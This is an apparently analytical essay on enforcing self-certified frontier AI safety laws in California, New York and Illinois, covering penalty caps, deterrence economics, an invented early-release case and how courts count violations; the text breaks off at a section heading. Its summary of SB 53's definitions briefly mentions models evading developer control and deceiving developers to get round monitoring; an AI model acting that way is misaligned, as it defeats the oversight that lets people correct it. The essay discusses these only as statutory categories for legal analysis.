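# Enforcing self-certification in frontier AI law: attorneys general, private lawsuits, audits and the size of penalties

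## What frontier AI developers certify about themselves, and who can penalise them

Frontier AI models are the largest general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and its competitors. Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a law regulating the companies that train them. The laws address catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, but leave most of the safety work to the companies. Each developer writes its own safety rules, tests its models against them and tells the public whether it has followed them.

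Under self-certification, the regulated firm assesses and declares its own compliance, and no authority approves the product before release. An approval regime, such as the one for new airliners, requires the firm to wait until a public authority has examined the evidence and given its consent.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the enacted text, opens with the legislature's findings that the major developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The act made publishing them compulsory. Whether anyone can rely on the resulting declarations depends on the size of the penalty for a false one, the chance that someone detects and proves the violation, and who may act on it.

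### Which developers SB 53 covers

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it has been in force since January 1, 2026.

Coverage depends on computing power and revenue. A frontier model is a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, was more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

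All frontier developers have some duties, but only large ones must keep a safety framework and face civil penalties. A civil penalty is money paid to the state for breaking a law, and it requires neither a criminal conviction nor proof of anyone's loss. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could therefore train a model above the computing threshold, publish nothing about it, and owe no penalty under SB 53.

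Nearly every duty refers to catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
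- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the billion-dollar threshold. Ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice to one user, fall outside the definition.

### What a developer must publish and report

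The central document is the frontier AI framework, which SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish. In it, the developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the resulting safeguards, the review before a release, the use of outside evaluators, the protection of model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) and the risks from using a model inside the company.

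The act does not require a developer to meet a safety standard set by the state. The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, but the act contains no capability threshold and no list of required safeguards. Two companies could publish very different frameworks and both comply. The duty to follow the framework is therefore only as strict as the promises in it. A court can establish whether a developer kept a promise not to release a model before outside testers had examined a particular safeguard, but a general promise to apply suitable mitigations is much harder to break.

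The developer can also change its promises without any official's approval. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. SB 53 has no rule on which version binds the developer in the meantime.

For each new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report by the day of release. Every frontier developer must include basic information, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large frontier developer must also summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. Developers do not sign a certificate, so these summaries are the closest thing to a formal declaration of compliance for a given model. The developer may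 include them in a longer document such as a system card, the technical report that companies usually issue with a model. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if it explains why, as far as those concerns permit, and keeps the full text for five years.

SB 53 requires no transparency report for a model that only the developer's own staff use, because the law counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it. Large developers instead send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The public does not see these summaries.

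Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. Where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
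- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring.

Deception is the only item on the list that requires no actual harm. It counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore see a serious near miss, with nobody hurt and no deception by the model, and not have to report it to the state.

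SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. For large frontier developers, the ban extends to statements about their implementation of, or compliance with, their own frameworks. A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

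### The punishable acts and the cap

Under the penalty section of SB 53, a large frontier developer is liable if it

- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the act requires;
- makes a false or misleading statement of the prohibited kind;
- fails to report a critical safety incident as the act requires; or
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

The good-faith exception protects only statements. If a developer skips a test that its framework requires, but reasonably believes it has followed the framework and says so, the statement is lawful. The state can still seek a penalty for the skipped test, because skipping it is a failure to comply with the framework.

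The penalty is "dependent upon the severity of the violation" and may not exceed $1 million per violation. The act contains no scale of severity. The cap does not rise for repeat violations and is the same for a company with $600 million in revenue as for one with $60 billion.

Only California's Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, may sue to recover these penalties. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and can pass them on to other authorities, but SB 53 gives it no power to fine developers. The act also overrides any frontier-safety rules that cities and counties adopted on or after January 1, 2025. Its penalty section provides only for monetary penalties, not for withdrawing a model, suspending training or inspecting a developer's records.

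### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on December 19, 2025, and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, S. 8828 (published by the New York State Senate), repealed the earlier article and replaced it with text close to California's.

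Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

The three statutes share most of their definitions almost word for word. They differ mainly in the deadlines for incident reports, the penalty cap for repeated violations and the duty to commission an audit.

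| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers open to the main penalties | More than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue the year before | Same | Same |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
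| Cap for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cap for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Who may sue for the penalty | Attorney General only | Attorney General | Attorney General only |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the Attorney General |
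| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Private right of action over the developer's safety duties | None | None | None |

Some sources still cite maximum penalties of $10 million or more for two of these laws, but those figures come from superseded texts. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 lists an amendment that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's caps were $10 million and $30 million before the amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

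New York penalises the same acts as California. Illinois penalises those acts and also the failure to have a third party perform the yearly audit. The money from Illinois penalties goes into a fund of the Attorney General's office.

Both later statutes also let an agency impose a small penalty itself, without going to court. A large developer must file a statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contact persons. If it fails to file, or fails to correct false information in the statement, the agency may impose a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. This power covers only the filing, and the Attorney General handles cases in which a developer ignores its safety framework.

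New York's law is stricter than California's in some respects. A framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten subjects, and a developer needs the new office's agreement to submit its summaries of internal risk on a schedule other than every three months. The office can also write regulations, including ones that require developers to report more than the statute does now.

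Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as a de facto national standard, since developers operate the same models in all three states and across the country. A single departure from a developer's framework can therefore break all three laws. From 2028, when Illinois's framework duty is in force, a developer with no previous violations could owe up to $1 million to each state for that departure, or $3 million in total. A developer that had already violated each law once could owe up to $7 million for its next departure: $1 million in California and $3 million in each of the other two states.

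Federal standards could later replace some of these state requirements. California and New York allow their agencies to designate a federal standard for incident reporting that is at least substantially equivalent to their own, and a developer may then follow that standard instead. Illinois goes further and lets developers follow a designated federal standard in place of the whole act, but only if the standard also requires independent audits comparable to those in SB 315. In all three states, a developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates the state law.

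### Three backstops

Outsiders have three main ways to check a developer's declaration or act on a false one: lawsuits by state attorneys general, private lawsuits and audits. State attorneys general can sue for the penalties in the frontier statutes. They can also use older, more general law, because all three statutes leave existing remedies intact. In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the way it had tested its models. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleged a public nuisance and a violation of the Unfair Competition Law, California's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Most private plaintiffs have to find their claim in other law, because the frontier laws give them no right to sue (a "private right of action") over violations of the safety duties themselves. However,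 employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger can sue under SB 53. An auditor examines the developer from inside, and may be an independent firm that the developer retains, as Illinois will require, or a public authority with its own legal powers to inspect.

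## When a fine deters: the $1 million cap against the gain from a violation

A company that weighs only money will break a rule when it expects to gain more than it expects to pay. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, built an economic theory of law enforcement on this comparison. He assumed that a person commits an offence if they expect to benefit more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everybody else but face different costs and benefits. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey for a dictionary of economics, trace the idea to the eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham.

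Let G be the company's gain from a violation, F the fine, and p the probability that the company actually has to pay it. The expected penalty is p × F, and the company complies when

p × F ≥ G, which is the same as F ≥ G/p.

Suppose a factory saves $100,000 by not repairing a filter, and the authorities catch and fine one such factory in ten. A fine of $100,000 would not deter the owner, because the expected penalty is $10,000. The fine would have to be $1 million for the expected penalty to equal the savings.

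The probability p is the chance that somebody notices the violation, the Attorney General sues, and a court finds against the company. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to a change in the probability than to a change in the punishment. In the formula, doubling either one doubles the expected penalty, but raising the probability means paying investigators, while writing a higher fine into a statute costs almost nothing. Becker therefore concluded that a state able to choose both should set the fine as high as it can and spend less on detection.

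California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Better detection can make up for a low fine only to a point, because the chance of being caught cannot exceed 100%. If a violation brings in more than $1 million, a single penalty will not deter a developer that cares only about money, even if the state catches every violator.

### An invented case: a model released four weeks early

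The following case is invented, with round numbers. A large frontier developer has promised in its frontier AI framework not to release any model that can give expert-level help with biological weapons until it has a working filter that detects and blocks requests for such help. Its newest model can give that help, but the filter needs another four weeks of work. A competitor is about to launch, so the developer releases the model without the filter and states in a transparency report published the same day that it has followed its framework. It adds the filter four weeks later.

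The model brings in $2 billion a year, and half of that is profit. Four weeks of profit are therefore worth

G = $2 billion × 0.5 × 4/52 ≈ $77 million.

If the developer puts the chance of a penalty at one in five (p = 0.2), the fine would have to reach $77 million / 0.2, or about $385 million, to make the early release unprofitable. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, so the expected penalty is $0.2 million and the developer's expected net gain is about $76.7 million.

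The model earns about $114,000 in profit every hour, so an expected penalty of $0.2 million outweighs the gain from an early release only if the developer releases the model less than two hours early. If the state caught every violator and fined each one the full $1 million, the limit would be just under nine hours.

The $77 million figure assumes that the developer would otherwise lose those four weeks of profit for good. That is reasonable if a newer model will replace this one on a fixed date. If a delay would instead push the model's commercial life back by four weeks, the developer would earn the same profit four weeks later. On $1 billion of profit over a one-year life, with capital costing 10% a year, that delay would cost about $7.7 million. The gain could also be much higher than $77 million, since the first company to offer a new capability may win customers who stay for years.

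The table gives the smallest fine that would deter a violation, G/p, for several gains and probabilities.

| Gain from the violation | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 50% | p = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000: a document the developer does not write | $2 million | $500,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| $7.7 million: four weeks' profit on a model with $200 million in yearly revenue | $154 million | $38 million | $15 million | $7.7 million |
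| $77 million: the invented case | $1.5 billion | $385 million | $154 million | $77 million |
| $231 million: the same model released twelve weeks early | $4.6 billion | $1.2 billion | $462 million | $231 million |

A $1 million fine is enough to deter a violation only in the top row, and only if p is at least 10%. Lawsuits by the other states would change little. If California, New York and Illinois all sued over a first violation, each with a 20% chance of success, the developer's expected penalty would rise to $0.6 million.

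Larger caps that California legislators considered would also have fallen short in this case. SB 53's earlier maximum of $10 million gives an expected penalty of $2 million at p = 0.2. SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for a later one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. If the invented model took $1 billion of computing to train, the expected penalty would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. Both are below $77 million, though a slightly higher chance of detection, about 0.26, would have raised the second to that level.

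Court errors raise the required fine further. Polinsky and Shavell show that wrongful penalties weaken deterrence just as wrongful acquittals do, because a company that may have to pay even when it obeys the law has less reason to obey it. If a developer has a 20% chance of a penalty when it breaks its framework and a 5% chance when it follows it, only the difference of 15 percentage points deters violations, and the fine in the hypothetical case would have to rise from $385 million to about $513 million. Vaguely worded frameworks make both kinds of error more likely.

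### Gain or harm as the measure of the fine

Economists of law enforcement do not usually aim to stop every violation, because enforcement costs money. Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* that Becker looked for the level of crime at which society's total loss is smallest. Polinsky and Shavell accordingly base the right fine on the harm. In their basic model, the fine is h/p plus the state's cost of imposing it, where h is the harm from the violation and p is the probability that the violator is fined. Leaving that cost aside, the expected fine equals the harm, so a company breaks the rule only when it gains more than others lose.

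For a framework violation, h has to mean expected harm, because SB 53 punishes a developer for ignoring its framework whether or not anyone gets hurt. Polinsky and Shavell call this kind of penalty act-based. Where a disaster could cost more than the company owns, an act-based penalty lets the state collect a smaller sum for each dangerous act instead of waiting for a loss that the company could never repay. But someone has to estimate the expected harm, and nobody can do that with much confidence for a rare catastrophe.

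Even so, the cap looks low by this measure. At p = 0.2, a $1 million fine matches an expected harm of $200,000. The property-damage threshold in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is $1 billion, so the fine would be adequate only if four weeks without the filter raised the chance of a billion-dollar incident by no more than 1 in 5,000. Counting deaths would lower that limit.

Self-certification is a reason to base the fine on the developer's gain rather than on the expected harm. The law requires a developer to publish its framework and report on its compliance so that other people can rely on what it says. They cannot rely on it if the developer may break its word whenever it judges that its profit would exceed the expected harm. A fine of at least G/p makes breaking the promise unprofitable, and the state can set it without knowing how likely a catastrophe is.

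### Why valuation is a poor yardstick, and when size still matters

A $1 million fine looks trivial beside a large company's revenue or valuation. A developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in about 13 minutes, and one at SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold does so in about 17.5 hours. The maximum penalty is 0.0002% of a $500 billion valuation.

Published figures for real developers are often less reliable than such comparisons suggest. The press usually reports a private company's revenue as an annualised run rate, which is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year. The company's valuation usually comes from a funding round, in which a few investors set a price for a small part of the company. SB 53's revenue threshold is not based on either figure.

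More importantly, these comparisons show only that a company could afford the fine, and a company that can afford it may still choose not to risk it. If a company can save $5 million by skipping a test but expects to pay $6 million for doing so, it is better off running the test, whether the company is worth $1 billion or $500 billion.

Legal scholars have made this argument about punitive damages, which courts award on top of a victim's loss in order to punish the defendant. *Punitive Damages and the Rule of Law* concludes that a defendant's wealth is irrelevant to deterrence and that courts should not admit evidence of it. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) instead justify such damages by the injurer's chance of escaping liability, which the formula accounts for through p.

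A developer's size matters indirectly, mainly because larger developers tend to gain more from a violation. Four weeks of sales are worth ten times as much to a developer with a $2 billion product as to one with a $200 million product. The same cap will therefore deter the larger developer less, even though neither judges the fine as a share of its total wealth.

The argument that a company's wealth doesn't affect whether a fine deters it holds only to the extent that the company is after profit. The head of a company may also want to be first with a new capability for prestige, or because they believe a rival would handle it worse. A fine then has to outweigh something that has no market price, and a rich company can spend more to get it than a poor one can.

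Fines can also be too large for smaller developers. A $385 million fine would take nearly two thirds of the revenue of a company that brings in $600 million a year. If the company could not pay that much, a larger fine would not deter it any more. The risk of ruin could also make a small developer more cautious than the formula implies, while a very large one can treat a fine of that size as an ordinary business risk.

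Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, found no significant relation between a firm's size and its legal penalties for breaking environmental law. They read this as evidence against the view that large companies face unusually small penalties. They could also explain very little of the variation in penalties between cases, so a company would have had trouble predicting its own.

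SB 53 at least makes the upper limit on fines predictable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists an amendment that raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Together with the cut in the maximum penalty, this lowered the largest possible fine for one violation from 10% of yearly revenue to 0.2% for a company right at the threshold.

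A low cap also weakens marginal deterrence, the economists' term for the extra discouragement that comes from penalising worse offences more heavily. Under SB 53, courts set the penalty according to the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. If the invented developer already expects to pay the maximum for four weeks without the filter, it faces no larger fine for leaving the filter out for a year, unless a court counts the longer period as additional violations.

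### Cheap duties and expensive ones

Promises that can delay a release are the most expensive for a developer to keep. Other duties in SB 53 cost far less to meet, and for some of them a fine of up to $1 million is a serious threat.

The duty to publish a framework is the clearest example of a rule the fine can enforce. If the work takes a few employees several weeks, a developer might save $100,000 or $200,000 by not doing it. Anyone can see from the company's website that the document is missing, so p is high, and the expected penalty of several hundred thousand dollars is larger than the saving. The legislature noted that the major developers had published frameworks before the act required them, which suggests that the cost to them was modest. Data Privacy and Security Insider, a legal news site, calls $1 million per violation a high ceiling that is likely to encourage companies to comply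 and keep records, which is a fair assessment for the duty to publish.

The argument is less convincing where a document's content could hurt the developer. A transparency report has to summarise the results of the risk assessments. If those results would frighten off customers, the developer gains much more by leaving them out than it would save by not writing a few pages. An omission inside a published report is also harder to notice than a missing report.

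Incident reports raise the same difficulty. Filling in the form takes little work, but telling the state about an incident can lead to an investigation or a lawsuit. SB 53 reduces this risk somewhat by exempting the reports from California's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised and aggregated information about them. The office may still pass a report on to other authorities. If a developer expects an incident report to cost it $20 million in legal trouble, and puts the chance of a penalty for hiding the incident at 10%, the fine would have to exceed $200 million for reporting to be cheaper.

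An honest statement about compliance has no direct cost, so a developer gains from a false one by avoiding the financial consequences of the truth. In the invented case, an honest transparency report would have revealed that the filter was missing. If that admission would have forced the developer to hold the model back, the false statement protects the same $77 million as skipping the safeguard, and a separate fine of up to $1 million for the statement adds little deterrence.

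Promises inside a framework also differ widely in cost. A developer may have promised to pay an outside evaluator $300,000 to examine each model. If the examination delays nothing, a $1 million fine is enough to make the developer keep this promise as long as p is at least 30%. The promise costs far more to keep if the release has to wait for the result, because each day of waiting costs about $2.7 million in profit for the invented model.

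A fine capped at $1 million is therefore best at deterring companies from skipping paperwork or avoiding modest, predictable expenses. It is worst at deterring them from releasing a valuable model they promised to hold back, though that promise is the one most likely to matter if the model is dangerous.

### Changing the promise instead of breaking it

The hypothetical developer can lawfully release its model early by amending its framework to drop the promise about the filter. This option changes what the developer gains from a violation.

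Let A be the cost to the developer of publicly admitting that it has weakened its safety rules. Customers may leave, employees may protest, and legislators may ask for stricter laws. The developer gains the same four weeks of profit whether it amends the framework or quietly breaks it, but it pays A if it amends and an expected penalty of p × F if it breaks the framework. Breaking the framework is the better choice only if p × F is smaller than A. As long as A is below $77 million, the expected penalty has to exceed only A, rather than the whole profit from the early release, to deter a quiet violation.

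If a developer has a 20% chance of being fined $1 million, its expected penalty is $200,000. That is enough to make it amend its framework openly if the public admission would cost it $150,000. If the admission would cost $10 million, the fine would have to be at least $50 million.

The fine can keep the declaration honest, so that customers, competitors and the state know that the developer has lowered its standard and can respond, but it does not put the filter in place in either case. The filter survives only if the public admission would cost the developer more than the four weeks of profit, which depends on how people react.

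The timing rule also leaves a gap, because four weeks is less than the 30 days a developer has to publish an amendment. The developer in the example could change its framework on the day of release and publish the new version once the filter was working. A court would then have to decide which version bound the developer in the meantime. The transparency report limits this tactic, because it is due by the day of release and must not mislead readers about the developer's compliance.

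### Whether reputation does the deterring

The case for a low cap is much stronger if customers and investors punish a developer themselves. The law firm Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* warns companies that they could lose goodwill among AI users in addition to facing the state's penalties. Wehrly's *CEJS Fellowship Summary* describes the total penalty as legal sanctions plus reputational losses, so where reputational losses are small, legal sanctions must provide more of the deterrence.

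If R is the reputational loss and q is its probability, the developer complies when p × F + q × R is at least G. q may be higher than p, because a newspaper can expose a broken promise even if the Attorney General never wins a case. If q is also 0.2, the hypothetical developer complies only if R is at least about $384 million.

Firms do suffer losses of that size, and much larger, after accounting fraud. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined all 585 firms against which US federal authorities brought enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. They measured how far each firm's share value fell as news of the misconduct came out, then subtracted the legal penalties and the part of the fall that corrected an inflated share price. They attributed the rest to lost reputation, meaning lower future sales and higher costs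 of finance and contracts.

The firms lost 38% of their market value on average. About a quarter of that loss came from the correction of the inflated price, 8.8% from legal penalties, and two thirds from lost reputation. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm, and the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large. Karpoff and his co-authors concluded that it is a mistake to consider only legal penalties when setting policy.

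These figures have two limitations. The reputation figure is what remains after subtracting the other two parts, so it includes any measurement error. The sample also contains only firms that the authorities caught. Karpoff and colleagues could give only a rough idea of how many escaped, so they declined to draw strong conclusions about the best size of legal penalties.

The results for pollution are very different. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that firms lost market value after breaking environmental law, but that the losses were about as large as the legal penalties. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, published under the same title, the study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured the unusual movement in each firm's share price over two days around the first press report. It had data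 on fines for 148 of the violations.

Share values fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation and 1.58% when it reported formal charges. Where penalty data existed, the average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, and the average cost of cleanup or compliance was $93.6 million. Legal costs averaged 2.26% of the firm's market value, more than the average 0.62% fall in share value. Without the cases that the press first reported at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, but that share was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

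Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated this analysis and confirmed the result, then applied the same method to more recent violations. Share prices fell less than in the earlier period, and the average reputational penalty was again statistically insignificant.

The likely explanation is that accounting fraud harms investors and lenders, who can refuse to deal with the firm again or demand better terms, while pollution mostly harms neighbours and other outsiders, who have no business with the firm to withdraw. Catastrophic risk from an AI model resembles pollution in this respect, because most of the people who might die in a biological attack are not the developer's customers. Customers may even benefit from getting the model four weeks sooner, and few would notice the missing filter.

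A false declaration of compliance is closer to fraud. A bank or government department that bought access to the model because of the developer's safety claims has been deceived and may wonder what else the developer has misrepresented. Concern for reputation should therefore deter false declarations more than it deters weak safeguards, especially among developers that sell to cautious institutions.

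A very large developer would need to lose only a little of its value for reputation to matter. The $384 million in the invented case is 0.13% of $300 billion. Share-price studies cannot reliably distinguish so small a movement from ordinary daily swings, so the environmental results do not rule out such a loss. A high valuation may make a developer easier to deter in this one respect, because it has more to lose if its partners stop trusting it. The studies of fraud and pollution cannot show whether partners would stop trusting a developer that broke a promise about catastrophic risk, so a legislature that relies on that loss of trust is taking a gamble.

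A penalty could help trigger the reputational loss. A judgment that a developer broke its own safety framework would give customers better evidence than a disputed press report, even if the fine were only $1 million. For a large developer, the finding could do more harm than the fine.

### Fines as prices, and the case against very large ones

A small fine may increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. In 2000 Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published *A Fine Is a Price*, which reports an experiment in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. For four weeks they recorded how many parents collected their children late. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, roughly $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. At those six, late collections rose over the following weeks to about twice their earlier level and stayed high even after the centres abolished the fine.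 There was no comparable change at the other four, which had no fine.

One explanation is that parents had felt an obligation to the teachers and came to see lateness as a service they could buy. A developer could similarly come to see $1 million as a modest charge for releasing a model early, and managers who had thought of the framework as binding might start weighing the cost of ignoring it.

The comparison is limited because ten day-care centres are a small sample, and parents who know the teachers personally differ greatly from a company with a legal department. The day-care fine was simply added to a bill, whereas a penalty under SB 53 requires a public lawsuit and a finding that the company broke the law. The experiment is also irrelevant to a developer that cares only about money, because such a developer already treats every fine as a price. But if a developer keeps its promises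 partly out of a sense of duty, a token fine could lead to more violations than no fine at all.

In Polinsky and Shavell's theory, a fine can acceptably work as a price if it is set at the right level, because a company that faces an expected fine equal to the harm will make the decision that is best for society. The theory also gives reasons not to set fines as high as possible. The possibility of an enormous penalty burdens people who dislike risk, wrongful penalties discourage useful activities, and companies that fear a mistaken finding of fault may take precautions that cost more than they are worth.

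*The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* questions whether very large punitive awards deter at all. It compares US states that allow punitive damages with states that do not on accident rates, chemical spills, medical malpractice injuries and other measures, and finds no significant deterrent effect. It also argues that such awards do substantial economic harm because they are imposed at random.

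This evidence is a stronger argument against unpredictable penalties than against high ones. A company can plan for a statutory fine if it knows which acts will trigger it and how courts will set the amount. The comparison between states may also understate the effect of punitive damages, because a company that sells the same product everywhere has to guard against the strictest state. Still, a fine of several hundred million dollars for an honest misreading of a vague framework would be hard to defend, which is a reason to reserve the highest fines for deliberate violations.

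Self-certification can make a higher cap less effective, because the developer writes the promises that the state enforces. If breaking a specific promise could cost $385 million, the safest response is to stop making specific promises. The invented developer could replace its commitment to a working filter with a statement that it will apply suitable safeguards before release, which a court would find much harder to enforce, whatever the fine. Raising the cap would therefore do more good if the law also required frameworks to contain certain commitments, such as named tests that a developer must complete before releasing a model.

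## How violations are counted, and penalties that grow with the firm

SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, so the most a developer can owe depends on how many violations a court finds. For the hypothetical developer's four weeks without a filter, the maximum is $1 million if the court counts the whole period as one violation and $28 million if it counts each day separately.

### What counts as one violation

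*California § 22757.15* (2025), the penalty section of SB 53, sets its limit "per violation", but neither the section nor the act's definitions explain what counts as one violation. New York's amending bill, *S. 8828*, defines sixteen terms but not "violation". The penalty section of Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted text of SB 315, distinguishes a first violation from later ones but does not explain where one ends and the next begins.

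A court would probably start from the list of punishable acts. The hypothetical developer committed two of them by breaking its framework and then making a false statement about it. The table shows how the maximum penalty changes with what counts as one violation, also assuming that the developer sent its false report to 5,000 business customers.

| Unit | Violations in the invented case | Maximum under SB 53 | Expected penalty at p = 20% |
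|---|---|---|---|
| The release as a whole | 1 | $1 million | $0.2 million |
| Each punishable act | 2 | $2 million | $0.4 million |
| Each day without the filter | 28 | $28 million | $5.6 million |
| Each business customer that received the false report | 5,000 | $5 billion | $1 billion |

If the state catches 20% of violators (p = 20%), a court would have to find 385 violations to make the early release unprofitable. Counting each day as one violation would not be enough even if the state caught every violator, because the model earns about $2.7 million in profit a day and the penalty is capped at $1 million per violation.

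Developers in New York and Illinois have a good textual argument against daily counting. Both statutes set a penalty of $1,000 "for each day" that a company disclosure is missing, so the legislators evidently knew how to write a daily penalty and did not write one into the section on safety frameworks. The argument is weaker in California because SB 53 contains no daily penalty at all. An attorney general could reply that a developer "fails to comply" with its framework on every day that the promised filter is missing, and that a single fine for either a day's lapse or a year's lapse fits badly with the instruction to set penalties by severity.

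New York and Illinois also allow $3 million for a "subsequent" violation without specifying whether a court must have ruled on the first one before the higher limit applies. If no ruling is needed and each day is a separate violation, four weeks without the filter could cost $1 million for the first day and $3 million for each of the other 27, or $82 million in each state. If the whole period is one violation, the limit is $1 million. New York's new office could try to settle the question by regulation before the first lawsuit.

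### How California courts count: the pelvic mesh case

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) has the same gap. It allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation but does not define a violation, so the state's courts have long had to decide what counts as one. The most useful precedent for cases in which a company misstates the safety of its product is the California Court of Appeal's decision in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022).

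The Attorney General sued Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon in 2016 over surgical mesh implanted to treat incontinence and prolapse. The state argued that the instructions and marketing understated or left out serious risks, including chronic pain. After a nine-week trial without a jury, the court found 153,351 violations of the UCL and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law, a companion statute with the same $2,500 limit. It imposed $1,250 per violation, half of what the Attorney General had requested, for a total of $343,993,750.

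The trial court counted every deceptive instruction leaflet and every marketing communication as one violation. It reasoned that each was designed to bring in sales and therefore gave Ethicon an opportunity for gain. Courthouse News reported that the court could have awarded up to $2,500 per violation under each statute, so a communication that broke both could cost up to $5,000.

Ethicon wanted the court to count days instead, or to use the rate at which patients needed another operation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, filed by business groups supporting Ethicon, argued that where advertising is a process, violations should be counted by the number of consumers advertised to rather than the number of communications.

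The Court of Appeal upheld the trial court's method after reviewing three earlier decisions:

- In *Olson* (1979), an estate agent had placed a misleading advertisement in newspapers. The court refused to count every copy in circulation, because a single newspaper could then produce a penalty of more than $2.5 billion under each statute. It counted at least one violation per publication, plus one for each person who read the advertisement or responded to it.
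- In *Morse* (1993), a lawyer had posted misleading offers to homeowners, and the court counted every letter he sent.
- In *JTH* (2013), a tax preparation company had advertised on television and in newspapers. The court accepted a percentage of the total audience figures as the number of violations.

The court concluded that Ethicon's leaflets and brochures were more like the letters than the newspaper advertisement, because the company had aimed them at doctors who might implant the mesh and patients who might need it.

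The state did not have to prove the exact number. Its accountant used orders from Ethicon's sales staff to estimate how many brochures reached California, without subtracting those that nobody handed out. The judges would have preferred an estimate that excluded them, but Ethicon had admitted that it could not determine the number and had never proposed a better method.

The Court of Appeal was much stricter about proof of what was said in each communication. The trial court had also penalised conversations with doctors, although the state had no evidence of what the sales representatives had said. The Court of Appeal struck out those penalties, which came to nearly $42 million for 33,565 violations. NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, lists them as sales visits, sponsored meals and health fairs. The final penalty was $302,037,500, possibly the largest upheld under the two statutes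 in any reported California appeal.

### What the same method would give for an AI developer

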